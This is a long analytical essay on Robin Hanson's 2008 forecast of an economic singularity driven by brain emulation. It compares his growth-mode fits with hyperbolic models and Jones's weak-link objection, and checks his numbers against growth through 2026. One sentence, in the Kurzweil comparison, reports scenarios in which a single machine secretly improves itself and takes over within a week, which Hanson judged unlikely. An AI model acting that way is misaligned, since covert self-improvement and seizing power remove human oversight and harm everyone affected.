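# Robin Hanson's "Economics of the Singularity" (2008) and how its forecasts stand in 2026

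## What the essay claimed in 2008

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, wrote *Economics Of The Singularity* for the June 2008 issue of IEEE Spectrum. He argued that the world economy had switched to much faster growth at least twice, first with farming and then with industry, and that it could do so again. He thought the most likely trigger was a machine that could do a person's mental work, and he guessed that engineers would build one by copying human brains into computers. Hanson trained as a physicist and worked in aerospace before taking a doctorate in social science at Caltech in 1997. According to an author note in Reason magazine, he also did research in artificial intelligence from 1984 to 1993.

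Hanson's essay was the economics contribution to IEEE Spectrum's special report on the Singularity, a word with several meanings. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, launched the modern idea with a 1993 essay arguing that the arrival of machines more intelligent than people would make the future impossible to foresee. The inventor Ray Kurzweil then popularized the idea and added the hope that some people already alive would never have to die. In the report's introduction, *Waiting for the Rapture*, the editor was scornful about that hope ("The emperor isn't wearing anything, for heaven's sake"), but also complained that the debate was too rarely a real argument. The editor therefore invited neuroscientists, a roboticist, a philosopher and others, most of whom had taken no public side.

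### Steady eras and sudden jumps

Hanson mainly tracked world product, the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world economy produces in a year. He put it at about 50 trillion dollars. He described its growth by doubling time, which is how long it takes to double at a steady growth rate. Doubling time in years is roughly 70 divided by the yearly growth rate in per cent. Hanson's figure for the modern world was about 15 years, which corresponds to growth of 4.7 per cent a year.

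Hanson first argued that economic growth should be smooth. A tractor has thousands of parts, so even a large improvement in one of them improves the tractor only a little. Most gains are small and come from the people who build and use things, so they arrive steadily. The world economy has more interacting parts than any other man-made system and should therefore improve most smoothly. Whether growth speeds up or slows down depends on two forces. Innovators use up the easy ideas, which slows growth, but a larger economy can explore more ideas at once, which speeds it up.

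Hanson read the historical record as long stretches of steady growth separated by abrupt accelerations. Over roughly two million years of hunting and gathering, the human population rose from about 10,000 to about 4 million, doubling about every 250,000 years. Farmers doubled their numbers about every 900 years, some 250 times as fast. Industry cut the doubling time of world output to about 15 years, another 60-fold speedup. In his research papers, Hanson calls each of these eras a growth mode, a long period in which the economy grows at a roughly constant rate. A singularity, in his sense, is a fast switch from one growth mode to a much faster one, with growth remaining finite. He also suggested two earlier modes, the growth of animal brains and of the universe itself, but called them very speculative.

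Hanson argued that most famous inventions, including fire, writing, computers and plastics, did not change the growth rate of the era in which they arrived. Only the rare innovations behind farming and industry did, and he admitted that economists do not know precisely how or why the shift to industry happened.

### The difference from Kurzweil

Hanson never names Kurzweil in the essay, but the two disagree about something measurable. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) held that the rate of technical progress doubles about every ten years, and that this acceleration is itself speeding up. His best-known slogan was that the twenty-first century would bring 20,000 years of progress at today's rate. Princeton CITP's *How Much Progress?* converts this into growth of 7 per cent a year, or a doubling every decade. That growth is fast but steady, so Kurzweil's first claim fits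 within one of Hanson's eras.

The disagreement is over the second half. Kurzweil called the pattern "double exponential" growth, meaning that the doubling time keeps shrinking. By his count, computer speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. He argued that each technology eventually levels off but the next one takes over, so overall growth keeps accelerating. He applied the same law to the whole economy, citing American labour productivity, which grew 1.6 per cent a year until 1994, then 2.4 per cent, and reached 5.3 per cent in the quarter ending July 2000.

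Hanson found relatively steady growth in the economic historian Angus Maddison's figures for world product from 1950 to 2003. He saw no short-term acceleration that he could attribute to a particular technology, and little support for the idea that growth had sped up recently. Computers improved enormously over those years, but the growth rate of world product barely changed. Half a century of world output is better evidence than one good quarter at the end of a boom. Kurzweil argued that official statistics miss at least one percentage point a year of improvement in the quality of goods. But correcting a constant error would raise the growth rate by the same amount every year, so the error could hide an acceleration only if it kept growing.

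Hanson's account is also much harder to refute than Kurzweil's, because it allows decades of ordinary growth right up to the jump. If Kurzweil is right about the economy, growth should be visibly faster each decade, so a few decades of ordinary growth would be strong evidence against him.

Vinge, who wrote the closing essay of the special report, expected something more sudden than either. Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge’s Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* quotes him on a research group whose experiment finally works and transforms the world "in just a matter of hours." Hanson's own forecast doesn't require a machine smarter than a person. He mentioned stories similar to Vinge's, in which a single machine secretly improves itself and takes over within a week, but thought them unlikely any time soon.

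### What a third jump would look like

Hanson derived his numbers for the next transition by assuming it would resemble the last two. Growth would speed up by a factor of 60 to 250, and the world economy "would soon double in somewhere from a week to a month." If the change were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, relative to the pace of its era, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of a noticeable departure from normal fluctuations. Two years after that, it might have grown a million-fold, or about twenty doublings.

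The range of a week to a month does not follow from the 15-year figure. Fifteen years divided by 60 is three months, and divided by 250 it is about three weeks. Hanson probably started from a doubling time of about six years, which did not appear in the magazine. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) had fitted a curve to the historical data in which industrial growth is still accelerating and will eventually reach that rate. Six years divided by the same two factors gives a little over five weeks and a little over one week.

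Hanson estimated the date of the next transition by counting how many times the economy doubled in each era. It doubled nine times in the hunting era, seven times under farming and ten times so far under industry. If eras tend to contain similar numbers of doublings, "for some as yet unknown reason", the next transition is already overdue. Animal brain size doubled 16 times before humans appeared, and if the industrial era also lasts for 16 doublings, the transition comes around 2075. Six more doublings at 15 years each would run to the late 2090s, so this date too seems to assume that industrial growth speeds up first. Two or three past eras are very little evidence, and by calling the reason unknown, Hanson conceded that he had no theory to explain the pattern.

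### Why a copied brain

An innovation that improves one small sector could not produce such a jump. Hanson noted that even radical nanotechnology would mostly cut the cost of capital for manufacturing, which made up less than 10 per cent of American output. A machine that could replace human labour, however, would affect the whole economy, because wages make up about two-thirds of all income in rich countries and human time goes into everything.

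Hanson reviewed the usual proposals for building an intelligent machine. Some researchers hoped for a new Einstein with a general theory of intelligence, others for computers as powerful as the brain, and others for huge databases such as Cyc, a project that had spent 23 years collecting pieces of common sense, mostly by hand. Hanson guessed that the best chance of advanced machine intelligence within a century was to copy the brain rather than try to understand the mind.

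The method is whole brain emulation. Technicians scan a particular brain in enough detail to record the type and position of every part of every neuron. Modellers work out how each type of part turns incoming signals into outgoing ones. A computer then runs all the parts together, and if the scan and models are accurate enough, the result behaves as the original brain would. Hanson expected sufficiently cheap hardware and scans "in a few decades" if trends continued, but thought the models of neuron parts might well take longer. The first emulation might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy only millions, and the millionth copy perhaps thousands or less.

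That fall in cost is the core of Hanson's case for faster growth. Skilled labour has always been scarce because people take decades to raise and train, but in his scenario a factory could produce it on demand. A few well-trained minds would supply most of the copies, and there would be so many copies that their wages would fall to the cost of running them, far below what a human needs to live. Some might have bodies a few millimetres tall, with billions living in the volume of a single skyscraper. Investors would copy whichever minds worked best, and if those were docile, the population might consist mainly of trillions of copies of each of a few docile people.

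Human wages might rise in jobs where rich customers want a real person, or fall below subsistence if machines took over every task. In both cases, human labour would no longer earn most income, and the wealth of landowners and owners of machine businesses would grow about as fast as the economy. Hanson thought that even a small part of this wealth should let humans live comfortably, but he did not explain how people who own nothing would get a share.

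### Predictions and conditionals

The printed essay opens with a prediction, introduced by "I expect", of a discontinuity more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions. The last draft Hanson submitted was more cautious, saying that the future economy "may follow" a discontinuity "just as dramatic" as those two. He reproduced that draft on his blog, where he called the printed opening a bit too bold. The draft's wording better fits the rest of the essay, where most of the striking numbers are conditional.

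| Claim | How Hanson put it | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Growth speeds up 60 to 250 times | Conditional | The next jump resembles the last two |
| World product doubles in a week to a month | Conditional | The same |
| It doubles annually within three years of a noticeable departure | Conditional | The jump is as gradual as the Industrial Revolution |
| The next jump is "already overdue", or comes around 2075 | Conditional | Eras contain similar numbers of doublings |
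| Brain emulation is the best route to advanced machine intelligence within a century | His own guess | Other approaches stay slow |
| Hardware and scans are ready in a few decades | Forecast | Current trends continue |
| Human labour no longer earns most income | Stated firmly | Cheap machines can do most jobs |

The claims about technology could be shown to be wrong without any jump in growth. Several of the claims about growth could still hold if brain emulation fails, because Hanson wrote that machines able to do most important mental tasks as well as humans seemed sufficient on their own for very rapid growth. He thought emulation was the most likely route to such machines, but a different kind of AI with the same abilities would test the economic argument just as well.

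### Reception

Vinge praised Hanson's "spectacular insights" and thought the essay became weird only towards the end. Other readers doubted the technology. The economist Arnold Kling objected in a blog post (Kling 2008) that a brain depends on the physical experience of its body, so an emulator that had never lived in his body while he learned to catch a baseball could not direct that body to catch one. Commenters answered that a copy of an adult brain would carry over whatever the original had learned. That seems right, since Hanson's method starts from the brain of a particular experienced person. Another commenter asked what it could possibly mean for the economy to double in a month, a rate that would multiply output about 4,000 times in a year. Kling replied that each month would bring twice as much real output as the last, and that the growth of the last fifty years would have looked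 just as ridiculous in 1500.

The physicist Steve Hsu, in *The Singularity, AI and IEEE* (2008), was confident that no singularity would come in his lifetime, because AI would have to replicate the vast amount of information that evolution has packed into the brain. Copying a finished brain is meant to avoid this problem, though Hsu was responding to the whole magazine issue and not to Hanson in particular. Martin Ford, in *The Economic Implications of Intelligent Machines* (2009), read Hanson as saying that investment income could make up for a steep fall in wages, provided that consumers own part of the new economy.

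The contributors to the special report hardly engaged with one another. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann's *Singular Simplicity* (2008) attacked the idea of following exponential technological growth to its logical conclusion, an idea closer to Kurzweil's argument than to Hanson's. The physicist Richard Jones recalled in *Coming soon (or not)* that his brief was to discuss whether nanotechnology could contribute to a singularity on Kurzweil's timescale. Hanson wrote that reading the issue saddened him because only Vinge responded directly to anyone else.

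### Ten years of earlier forecasts

Hanson had worked on the question since 1998, and his answers had changed. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), he was sceptical. He argued that a technology could produce explosive growth only if it raised the return on even the worst investment anyone makes, and he found it hard to see how any single technology could do that. He thought the accumulation of all new technologies might do it in about a century and a half. In the 2008 essay, he still holds that the effect must be this broad, and he proposes labour as the one input broad enough to produce it.

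In the same month, Hanson used a different method in an online post, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), and got a different answer. He treated history as a sequence of growth modes and suggested a transition within about 50 years to a doubling time of between one month and four years. That September he drafted the full paper on growth modes and announced *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998), a theoretical model in which intelligent machines could easily raise growth rates tenfold or more. By March 2000 he was presenting the revised growth paper under the heading *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* (2000), with a new doubling time of weeks. In another version of the abstract, he gave the doubling time in days and said only that the history "weakly suggests" it. Within about two years, his forecasts of the doubling time had ranged from days to four years, based on much the same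 history.

David Roodman, writing for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, credits Hanson's 2000 paper as the first to study economic output, and not just population, over such a span. Hanson retold the paper's argument for general readers in *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* in 2004. In 2016 he published *The Age of Em*, a book about the society that copied minds might build.

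## The evidence from the long record of economic growth

Hanson took the speed and date of the jump he described in 2008 from his paper on growth modes, and most of the essay's round numbers come from that paper's tables.

### Fitting two million years of output

Nobody measured world product before modern times, so Hanson used a series that economic historian Bradford DeLong had built largely from population estimates. Most people lived close to subsistence until recently, so population is a fair guide to earlier output. For dates before 10,000 BC, Hanson replaced DeLong's figures, which he called "forty year old speculations", with two newer estimates: about 10,000 people in 2 million BC and half a million around 750,000 BC. The series has 54 data points in the May 2000 version of the paper.

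Hanson described the growth record in two ways. The first is a sum of exponentials that are all present from the beginning, though the faster-growing ones start out tiny and take over one after another. He needed four, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years, and suspected that the 58-year one only smoothed the transition from farming to industry.

The second way, which he preferred, joins the modes with a CES combination. CES stands for constant elasticity of substitution, and economists mostly use the formula to combine inputs such as labour and capital:

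C(x, y, a) = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the output of the old mode, y is the output of the new one, and a sets how sharp the switch between them is. With a = 1 the formula is a plain sum. With a very large a it gives the larger of the two outputs, so the switch is instant. The overall growth rate is a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates, with a weight of y^a / (x^a + y^a) on the new mode. As a falls towards zero, that weight rises more slowly, even if y is growing much faster than x, so the switch takes longer. Hanson interpreted a value above 1 as a sign that the new mode replaces the old one, and a value below 1 as a sign that the two complement each other.

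| Mode | Doubling time | Becomes the largest | Speed-up over the mode before | Doublings of world product | Value of a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times | 8.9 | none |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 times | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 145 times | more than 9.2 | 0.094 |

The speed-up for hunting compares it with the growth of the largest animal brains, which doubled about every 34 million years.

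The average error was 1.7 per cent for the CES fit, 1.8 per cent for the sum of exponentials, and 10 per cent for the best hyperbola, a curve whose growth rate rises with its own height until it reaches infinity at a finite date. This gap is weaker evidence for growth modes than it looks, because the hyperbola ought to fit worse. Each of Hanson's formulas has eight adjustable numbers, while a simple hyperbola has about three, and he reported no correction for this difference.

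The last row of the table is odd because it has industry doubling every 6.3 years, although the actual economy took about 15, and overtaking the older economy only in 2020. Hanson's explanation was that the world is still in the middle of a long transition. With a = 0.094, the weight on industry climbs from 10 to 90 per cent between about 1806 and 2234. The preferred fit therefore has no steady industrial era yet, and growth should have been speeding up for two centuries and should still be speeding up now. Hanson thought the new mode might be organised science. The evidence for this was weak. It was that the number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world product took around a century to double.

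### From the fit to the forecast

Hanson made his forecast by treating each past speed-up as a sample of how large the next one might be. Dividing 6.3 years by the three speed-ups in the table gives doubling times of 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks. He called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate."

The precision depends on the choice of formula. With the sum of exponentials, the same method gave four candidate doubling times of about 18 days, five weeks, one year and four years. The 58-year mode splits the Industrial Revolution into two smaller accelerations, of about 15 times and 4 times, and smaller past jumps imply a smaller next one. The two formulas fit the data almost equally well, so the data don't show whether the next doubling time would be closer to two weeks or four years. The range of one month to four years that Hanson had announced in June 1998 looks more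 like the result of a sum of exponentials than of the CES formula.

The range of a week to a month in the IEEE Spectrum essay seems to mix two sets of numbers. Hanson's lower speed-up of 60 is 900 years divided by 15, the observed doubling time of the industrial economy, but the range matches the fitted doubling time of 6.3 years. If 6.3 years is right, the speed-up from farming to industry was about 145, not 60, and the range should be nine to 16 days. This is an inference from the arithmetic, since Hanson did not show his working in the essay.

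Hanson's date of 2075 has a similar origin. It assumes six more doublings, which end in late 2075 rather than the late 2090s if growth keeps accelerating along the CES curve. In the paper itself, the comparison with brain growth gave 2072, and other ways of counting gave dates from 1976 to 2120.

Between versions, Hanson also became less certain about when growth would speed up, but he forecast a faster rate. In May 2000 he wrote that the world economy "will likely see" a very dramatic change within a century, with a doubling time perhaps as short as two weeks. In the later version that Holden Karnofsky quotes in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, he wrote that the economy "could see" such a change, with a doubling time of "roughly two weeks or less".

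### How the fits have performed

In his own test, Hanson fitted both formulas to the data up to 1900 and used them to predict how much world product would grow by 2000. The sum of exponentials predicted a factor of 35 and the CES formula a factor of 22, while the actual factor was 37. The CES fit to the pre-1900 data also put industry's overtaking date at about 2060, forty years later than the fit to the full data, though it gave nearly the same doubling time (6.4 years). Hanson concluded that the method is better at predicting growth rates than timing. That seems fair, but the result is also awkward for the essay, because both the 2075 date and the fortnight-scale doubling times rely on the CES formula, which did worse in this test.

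The years since 2000 are a second test. According to Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), world product doubled between 2000 and 2019, to about 74 trillion dollars in 1990 purchasing power. That is growth of about 3.7 per cent a year. Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* uses the same series.

Hanson's 15-year doubling time comes from a more generous measure of growth. DeLong (1998) estimated that about three-quarters of world spending goes on kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800, so he multiplied the growth in output per head since then by an additional factor of four, "somewhat arbitrarily". Spread evenly over two centuries, this adds about 0.7 percentage points a year. A fair test of Hanson therefore needs growth figures both with and without the adjustment.

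| Growth in world product | 2000 to 2019 | 2008 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Steady doubling every 15 years | 2.4 times | 2.3 times |
| Hanson's CES fit | 2.7 times | 2.7 times |
| Actual, in 1990 purchasing-power dollars | 2.0 times | 1.9 times, if the 2000–2019 pace continued |
| Actual, with DeLong's allowance for new goods | 2.3 times | 2.2 times, if the 2000–2019 pace continued |

The lower two figures for 2026 are extrapolations that leave out the 2020 recession, so they are probably too high. The figures for 2019 are firmer. The forecast based on a steady 15-year doubling time was nearly right with DeLong's allowance and about a fifth too high without it. The CES fit was too high on either measure, because it has yearly growth rising from about 5.2 per cent in 2008 to 5.7 per cent in 2026. World product would have had to double again between 2019 and 2026 to return to that curve, and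 it came nowhere near doing so.

In Hanson's account, a jump could follow decades of ordinary growth, so such growth is not evidence against one. But it does remove the support for two of his numbers. Without the acceleration, the forecast doubling time after the jump goes back to three weeks to three months, rather than a week to a month, and the date of the jump moves to the 2090s or later. At the 19-year doubling time in the official figures, six doublings from 2008 would take until 2122.

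### Hyperbolic growth

The main rival to growth modes is the idea that growth has been accelerating all along, with the farming and industrial revolutions as bumps on one smooth curve. In its simplest form, the growth rate depends on the size of the economy, y:

growth rate = s × y^B

The number B is the scale effect. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is above zero, each doubling is shorter than the last by a fixed proportion, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. With B = 1, for example, each doubling takes half as long as the last.

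In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted this equation to two thousand years of population estimates and calculated that the number of people would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The curve failed long before that date because people began having fewer children. Births per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s, according to the United Nations figures that Roodman cites.

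The mechanism is a loop in which more people have more ideas, more ideas raise output, and more output feeds more people. The economist Michael Kremer described this loop in 1993 and found that it matched population history well. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* says the loop broke around 1880, when richer people began having fewer children, and that growth has been roughly constant since about 1900. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that growth over the last half-century has been far below the long-run trend.

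Roodman gave the hyperbolic model its most careful statistical treatment. A shock such as a plague changes the size of the economy from which later growth starts, so its effects build up. Earlier researchers had mostly fitted a smooth curve to the data and treated departures from it as noise. Roodman's model instead adds random shocks at every moment and works out the range of histories that could have followed. His preferred estimate, from data since 10,000 BC, puts the scale effect at 0.55 (standard error 0.05), so each doubling of output takes about two-thirds as long as the one before. In the model, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, and two other choices of data gave 2041 and 2060.

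Roodman took the projection of infinite output, which is physically impossible, as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest and could either explode or collapse. He also found that output in the first century of the Industrial Revolution was higher than the model would have predicted from earlier data, and that growth since 1960 has been persistently lower than predicted.

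The date at which the fitted curves reach infinity also keeps getting later. The hyperbola that Hanson fitted in 2000 reached infinity in 2004. When Roodman used only his own data up to 2000, the median date was 2031, and with DeLong's data it was 2022. Adding nineteen more years to his own data moved the median to 2047, so the predicted explosion was only about three years closer than it had been in 2000. A forecast date that is postponed almost as fast as time passes deserves little trust, and neither does the date from the CES fit, which has missed in the same direction.

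### How good are the early figures?

Both sides are fitting curves to numbers that may be badly wrong. The error margins Roodman uses to weight his data are 25 per cent for 1700, 75 per cent for AD 1 and 100 per cent for 10,000 BC. With margins that wide, an average fitting error of 1.7 per cent is almost no evidence that a curve matches what really happened.

The evidence is weakest for the hunting era. Hanson used an estimate of half a million people for 750,000 BC, which appears to contain an arithmetic mistake. Roodman multiplied the original source's figures for inhabited area and population density and got 9.65 million, and the source's author readily agreed that there was probably an error. The other early figure, 10,000 people, comes from genetic evidence about the breeding population from which living people descend, so many more people may have been alive at the time.

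These two points strongly affect the result. In the March 2000 table quoted by Finney (2000) in *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, the hunting economy doubled every 130,000 years, not 224,000, and grew only about ten times as fast as the mode before it. The figures for farming and industry are almost unchanged. If Hanson had applied a tenfold speed-up to the industrial economy, the next doubling time would have been about seven months.

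The data for the farming era are not much better. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel reviewed the available datasets and traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC to "a single speculative paragraph" in an older book. He found almost no evidence that growth had been accelerating before the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, and concluded that a one-off transition fits the evidence at least as well as the hyperbolic account he was challenging. His regression on population up to 1700 put the scale effect between -0.2 and 0.5. Zero, which would mean plain exponential growth, is well within that range, but he put little weight on the result because the data are poor.

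In his reply to Garfinkel, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted much of the criticism of the data but not the conclusion. He argued that people who throw out unreliable numbers should return to whichever theory was more plausible to begin with, which he thought was continuous acceleration with a lot of noise. He objected that three separate exponentials need more parameters and fit the period after 1500 terribly, though it is the only period with decent data. He also thought that people took sudden revolutions seriously mainly because of historical folklore, and that this folklore was no more reliable than the population figures.

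The objection about fit is strong against a model of three exponentials with sharp switches between them. Hanson's CES formula avoids it, but only by stretching the industrial transition over four centuries, and a transition that long is hard to tell from continuous acceleration. Garfinkel answered that nobody should expect a tidy curve during a transition, especially for the whole world, because industry reached different countries at different times. He also pointed to differences in what drives growth. Foragers who keep moving can't accumulate much capital, farmers can, and industrial economies have fossil fuels and organised research. Christiano replied that a long list of causes makes a sudden change less likely, unless something explains why they all changed together. Garfinkel thought one could believe they did without knowing why.

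Garfinkel and Christiano did not resolve their disagreement, and better data might not resolve it either. By the end, Garfinkel held only that the two accounts were about equally plausible, and Christiano summarized the historical evidence on another acceleration as "maybe, maybe not".

Roodman mostly sided with Christiano, but he was open to the idea that growth accelerates in episodes. In a comment on Garfinkel's post, he objected that Garfinkel had tested whether the growth rate rises in exact proportion to the economy (B = 1), when any value of B above zero leads to the same explosion. He also complained that Garfinkel, Hanson and most others in the literature never say what kind of errors their models allow. Without that, any curve fits, because the error term can absorb whatever the curve misses. In a good model, the errors should look random. It isn't clear that Hanson's do, since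 he reported that his main errors were swings lasting 500 to 1,500 years.

### What two or three transitions can show

If Hanson was right that history consists of growth modes, and that each speed-up is an independent draw from the same unchanging distribution, then the next speed-up has a one in three chance of falling between the two past ones, because it is equally likely to be the smallest, the middle or the largest of the three. If the jump from brain growth to hunting also counts, the chance of falling within the range of past speed-ups rises to one in two. So even on Hanson's own assumptions, the next doubling time is as likely to lie outside his range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks as inside it, and the sample gives almost no idea how far outside.

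The assumption itself has little support. Karnofsky considers Hanson's extrapolation reasonable as a best guess, but writes in Cold Takes that there aren't very strong reasons for growth modes to follow any particular pattern. Hanson suggested, as a partial reason, that a new mode may become possible only once the economy reaches a certain size. That would explain why the jumps come after a lot of growth, but not why the eras should contain similar numbers of doublings or why the speed-ups should be similar in size.

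Hanson later looked for more evidence in prehistory. In *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he said that his model predicts a smooth acceleration from about 100,000 years ago to nearly full-speed farming 5,000 years ago, with no separate revolution in human behaviour around 50,000 years ago. He cited finds that made change look gradual, including stone-tipped spears much older than archaeologists had thought and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan with artefacts typical of far later sites. But continuous acceleration also predicts gradual change. Gradual change also fits badly with his own table, where the switch to farming is the sharp transition. With *a* = 2.4, the weight on farming goes from 10 to 90 per cent in about 2,400 years.

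If the economy began doubling every two weeks and the new era lasted eight or nine doublings, that era would end in about four months. After a similar speed-up, the next era would last less than a day. Roodman points out in his 2020 paper that such a series of eras also ends in a singularity, even though each era grows at a steady rate. Hanson saw this difficulty and expected physical limits to stop the process within a few decades at most. So the growth-mode and hyperbolic accounts both break down if extended far enough, and no one can tell from past growth where that happens.

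The record shows that the world economy's growth rate has risen enormously, at least once and probably twice, and that people living before those changes had no good reason to expect them. That is enough to reject the view that growth of 3 or 4 per cent a year is a law of nature. But the record gives no assurance that another acceleration will come and no usable date for one, and it gives only a very loose idea of how large one would be.

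## The evidence from economic theory

Nothing in the growth record explains why the economy should speed up again, so Hanson's forecast needs a separate cause. His candidate is machine labour. He worked out its effects in a formal model in 1998, which he later revised, and in plain words in the 2008 essay.

### The flooded plateau

Machines have been replacing workers for two centuries without causing explosive economic growth, so Hanson had to explain why the next ones would be different. His answer in IEEE Spectrum relies on the distinction between complements and substitutes. Inputs are complements if more of one raises the value of the other, and substitutes if one can replace the other. A machine and a person are substitutes in any single task, but the tasks themselves are mostly complements. For example, a well-built car is worth more if it is also well designed and marketed.

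Hanson pictured the tasks in the economy as a landscape. Gourmet cooking and elite hairdressing are on the high ground, where people have the biggest advantage over machines. Machines do the tasks under the sea, and people and machines are equally good at those along the shore. As machines improve, the water rises. People lose the newly flooded tasks, but the tasks still above water become more valuable. When machines took over car assembly in the 1920s, machinists and car designers earned more, while saddle makers and stable hands earned less. Hanson judged that, up to 2008, the gains had outweighed the losses.

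That could change if machines became almost good enough to do a great many tasks, because a small further improvement would then give them most human jobs at once. Hanson argued that growth would speed up, partly because firms could produce workers on demand, which alone "could easily double or quadruple growth rates." The price of computing also falls much faster than the economy grows, and a workforce made of computers would get cheaper at the same pace. A faster-growing economy would use more computers and spend more on developing them, so computing would improve faster too.

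None of this depends on how the machines work or how quickly engineers bring them to human level, but their design does affect how sudden the change is. Hanson expected machines to take over most jobs at about the same time, because a copied brain would have roughly human strengths and weaknesses and would therefore reach human level at most tasks together. An AI that is brilliant at some tasks and poor at others takes over one group of jobs at a time, and there may never be a moment when most jobs are lost together.

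### Hanson's growth model

Suppose a machine worker costs 50,000 dollars, including its share of buildings and power supply, and earns 25,000 dollars a year after running costs. If its owners spend 10,000 dollars of that on themselves and put 15,000 into new machines, the machine workforce grows 30 per cent a year and doubles in under three years. A human workforce that grows 1 per cent a year takes 70 years to double, however profitable its employers are. For the machine workforce to double every month, each machine would have to earn back its full cost in about six weeks, even if the owners spent nothing on themselves.

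This example leaves out diminishing returns: as machine workers multiply, each new one finds less valuable work to do. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, includes them by starting from a standard model of the economy:

Y = A · L^α · K^β · M^γ

Y is output and A is the general level of technology. L is labour, M is ordinary computers that help workers without replacing them, and K is all other capital, including education. Hanson changes the textbook version by counting machine workers as well as people in L.

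Hanson tried to keep his other assumptions conservative. In his model, technology improves at a fixed rate whatever happens to the economy, investors demand a constant rate of interest, and doubling every input less than doubles output. But he also assumed that firms can build new machines instantly and that the machines never wear out, and both simplifications favor faster growth.

While computing is expensive, nobody builds machine workers, and wages rise with output per person. Once a machine worker costs less than the labour it replaces, investors keep buying more. If T is the growth rate of general technology, N that of the human population and D the rate at which computing gets cheaper, steady growth is:

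before machine workers: (T + αN + γD) / (1 − β − γ)

after machine workers: (T + (α + γ)D) / (1 − α − β − γ)

Population growth drops out of the second equation because firms no longer need more people to expand. Hanson set α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. He assumed that technology improves 1 per cent a year, population grows 1.5 per cent a year, and computer prices halve every two years, which makes D about 34.7 per cent. The first equation then gives a growth rate of 2.07 / 0.48, or 4.3 per cent a year, so output doubles every 16 years. The second gives 10.36 / 0.23, or 45 per cent a year, so output doubles every 18 months.

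Nearly all of this increase comes from cheaper computing. If computer prices stopped falling when the machine workers arrived, the second equation would give a growth rate of 1 / 0.23, or 4.3 per cent, which is the rate the economy started from. So in this model the ability to manufacture workers adds little to growth by itself, which is hard to reconcile with Hanson's claim in the essay that it could easily double or quadruple growth.

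The model is also a poor guide to the date or speed of a growth explosion, because small changes in its assumptions change the results a lot. When Hanson raised the three exponents by a fifth, the doubling time fell from 18 months to less than six. When he reserved some jobs for people, it rose to 27 months. In another version, where technology improves with experience, shifting less than one percentage point of output from human labour to computers cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. A slightly larger shift leaves no steady growth rate.

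Hanson also checked that the result did not require machines to become good at every job at once. He ranked all jobs by how much better people are at them than computers. If the human advantage is three times as large in the job three-quarters of the way up the ranking as in the job a quarter of the way up, machines could go from doing a quarter of all jobs to doing three-quarters in four years. That figure assumes output per person is already growing 22 per cent a year. With 2 per cent growth, the same equation gives six years, so the speed of the takeover doesn't depend much on rapid economic growth.

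Hanson cited his own historical projection to show that such speeds weren't absurd. Its median forecast was that the economy would switch to doubling every one to two years around 2025. That date has passed, and growth is still at ordinary rates. More important for the essay, the model's main result is a tenfold speed-up, far less than the economy would need to double in a week to a month.

### Weak links

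Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, makes the main objection in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). He accepts that machines may eventually do everything people can and that growth may then speed up, but he thinks weak links will delay the speedup. A weak link is a task that machines do not yet do well and that limits output however good they become at the rest. The standard example is the faulty rubber ring that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In computing, a desktop computer now has 100 million times the transistors that people could use in the 1970s, but its owner is nowhere near 100 million times more productive, because someone still has to decide which calculation to run and which hypothesis to test.

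Jones also points out that American income per person has grown about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, through the arrival of electricity, engines, antibiotics and computers. His slides from February 2026 show that information technology's share of American output has stayed at roughly 3 to 4.5 per cent since 1985. Computers spread widely, but their prices fell so fast that spending on them hardly rose relative to the economy. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, which Jones wrote with Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones, argued earlier, along the same lines, that sectors that improve slowly come to dominate spending and so determine how fast the whole economy grows.

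The CES formula that Hanson used to join growth modes can show how automation's effect on output depends on how strongly tasks complement each other. Suppose machines take over half of all tasks, by value, and do x times as much of that work as before, while the other half stays the same. Output is then multiplied by (½x^a + ½)^(1/a). If *a* is below zero, the two halves are strong complements and output has a ceiling, however large x gets. The ceiling disappears in the limit as *a* approaches zero, which is the case Hanson's model uses to combine jobs.

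| Output of the automated half | a near 0, as in Hanson's model | a = −1 | a = −4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.41 times | 1.33 times | 1.17 times |
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 1.8 times | 1.19 times |
| 1,000 times | 32 times | 2.0 times | 1.19 times |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 2 times | 1.19 times |

Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's article, reports one of Jones's illustrations. If AI replaced all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, output would rise by 19 per cent (the figure in the last column). Spread over ten years, that would add less than two percentage points a year to growth, and then the boost would end.

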